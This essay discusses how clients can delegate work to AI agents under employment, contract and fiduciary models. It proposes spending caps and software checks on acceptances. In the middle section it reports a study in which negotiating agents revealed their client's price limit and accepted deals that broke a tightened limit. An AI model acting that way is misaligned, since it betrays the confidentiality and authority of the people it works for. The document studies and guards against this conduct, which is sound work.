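A company can change an employee's work without a change order because the employee has agreed to follow the employer's directions within certain limits. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because it is expensive to make a separate contract for every task.

Herbert Simon's 1951 model shows when an employment contract is better than a sales contract. A sales contract fixes the task in advance, while under an employment contract the worker accepts a wage and lets the employer choose the task later from an agreed set. Employment is better if the employer doesn't yet know which task will be most useful and the worker doesn't much mind which one it is. For example, a hotel can send a cleaner it employs to whichever rooms empty first without amending the contract.

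An AI agent fits this model well in one respect, because it has no fee that depends on which task the client chooses. Most everyday use already resembles employment, with the user sending messages and the agent changing course. Tomašev and colleagues expect delegation to AI to involve less negotiation than a contract between people, at least for routine tasks that are easy to monitor. For high-stakes tasks, they think the cost of checking an agent could make a human cheaper.

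But a cleaner's hourly wage is the same in every room, while a new direction to an AI agent can raise the bill, so the client still needs a spending cap. An AI agent in a new session has only its instructions and files to go on, so it may miss a contradiction between today's instruction and last week's that an experienced employee might catch. Employment also depends on supervision, and one manager can direct only so many workers. People who run several agents at once, as many already do, may reach that limit quickly.

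The two models can work together if the written brief defines the set X. At level one of the three-level rule, the client directs the agent much like an employee. A level-three request falls outside X, so the client has to amend the brief.

### Duties instead of terms

A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, must act in another person's interest even where no clause says how. For example, a seller's agent who learns that a buyer would pay more should tell the seller. General duties like this one fill the gaps a contract leaves. As DeMott argues, an AI agent isn't a legal agent, so no court can enforce these duties against it. But a developer can still test whether it behaves as the duties require.

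Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, ran such a test on 17 models with downloadable weights. The models negotiated refunds, bills and sales for a simulated person, who set a limit and a range of offers that needed approval. To succeed, an agent had to reach the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Success rates ranged from 6% to 75%, compared with 92% for a simple fixed-rule program. Across all models, 48% of the 13,755 agreements involved at least one breach.

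Sixteen of the 17 models revealed their client's limit more often than they broke it. One agent asked an internet company for a $165 credit, mentioned in the same sentence that its client needed at least $145, and got exactly $145.

In 30% of the situations, the person tightened the limit partway through, which is a small change order. Of the agreements reached after that, 13% met the old limit but not the new one.

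The test didn't include the leading commercial models, and Liu turned off or reduced the models' reasoning, so the best current agents may do much better. The scripted opponent also exploited every limit it heard, which AI negotiators often fail to do. In a trial of remedies on one model, listing the duties in the prompt made no clear difference to the success rate. A software check on binding steps prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it couldn't stop the agent from revealing secrets because it didn't read the messages.

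### Agents that belong to different firms

The contract model fits better when a client hires an AI agent from another firm for a fixed fee. That firm has money and a reputation, can refuse work, and can sue or be sued. But its agent accepts instructions as readily as any other. If the client tells it to "add euros", the client may think the fee covers the addition, and the firm may not learn of the request until the agent has done the work. The contract should therefore state that messages to the agent can't change the fee or the deliverables until a named person at each firm approves, much as only a contracting officer can change a federal contract.

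The contract model fits best when each side has its own agent. Suppose an outside accounting firm holds the payment records, and its agent agrees to look up the currencies of the 300 old invoices for $60. Partway through, the client also asks for the exchange rate on each payment date. The price of this extra work is worth bargaining over because the accounting firm keeps whatever it charges, and it may have told its agent to charge heavily for extras. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents may come to act for organisations whose objectives the other side doesn't know. The cancellation pay they propose makes more sense here than when the client uses its own agent, because the accounting firm may have reserved staff to check the results.

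The client's agent may spend up to $40 on the exchange rates. If it tells the accounting firm "we can't go above $40", it will probably pay $40, even if the firm would have accepted $25. If the client lowers the limit to $20 during the negotiation and the agent misses the message, it may agree to $35. Software outside the model should store the current limit and check each acceptance against it before the acceptance is sent.

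The accounting firm can't see that limit, so it needs some other way to know whether the agent may agree to a change. Foster points out that an agent's ability to do something, such as send an acceptance, doesn't show that it has the authority to do it. The client could give the accounting firm a signed statement that its agent may approve changes of up to $100, and keep the real limit of $20 private. The higher figure reveals little about what the client is willing to pay. But if the software check fails and the agent agrees to $35, the client will probably have to pay it, because the accounting firm was entitled to rely on the statement.
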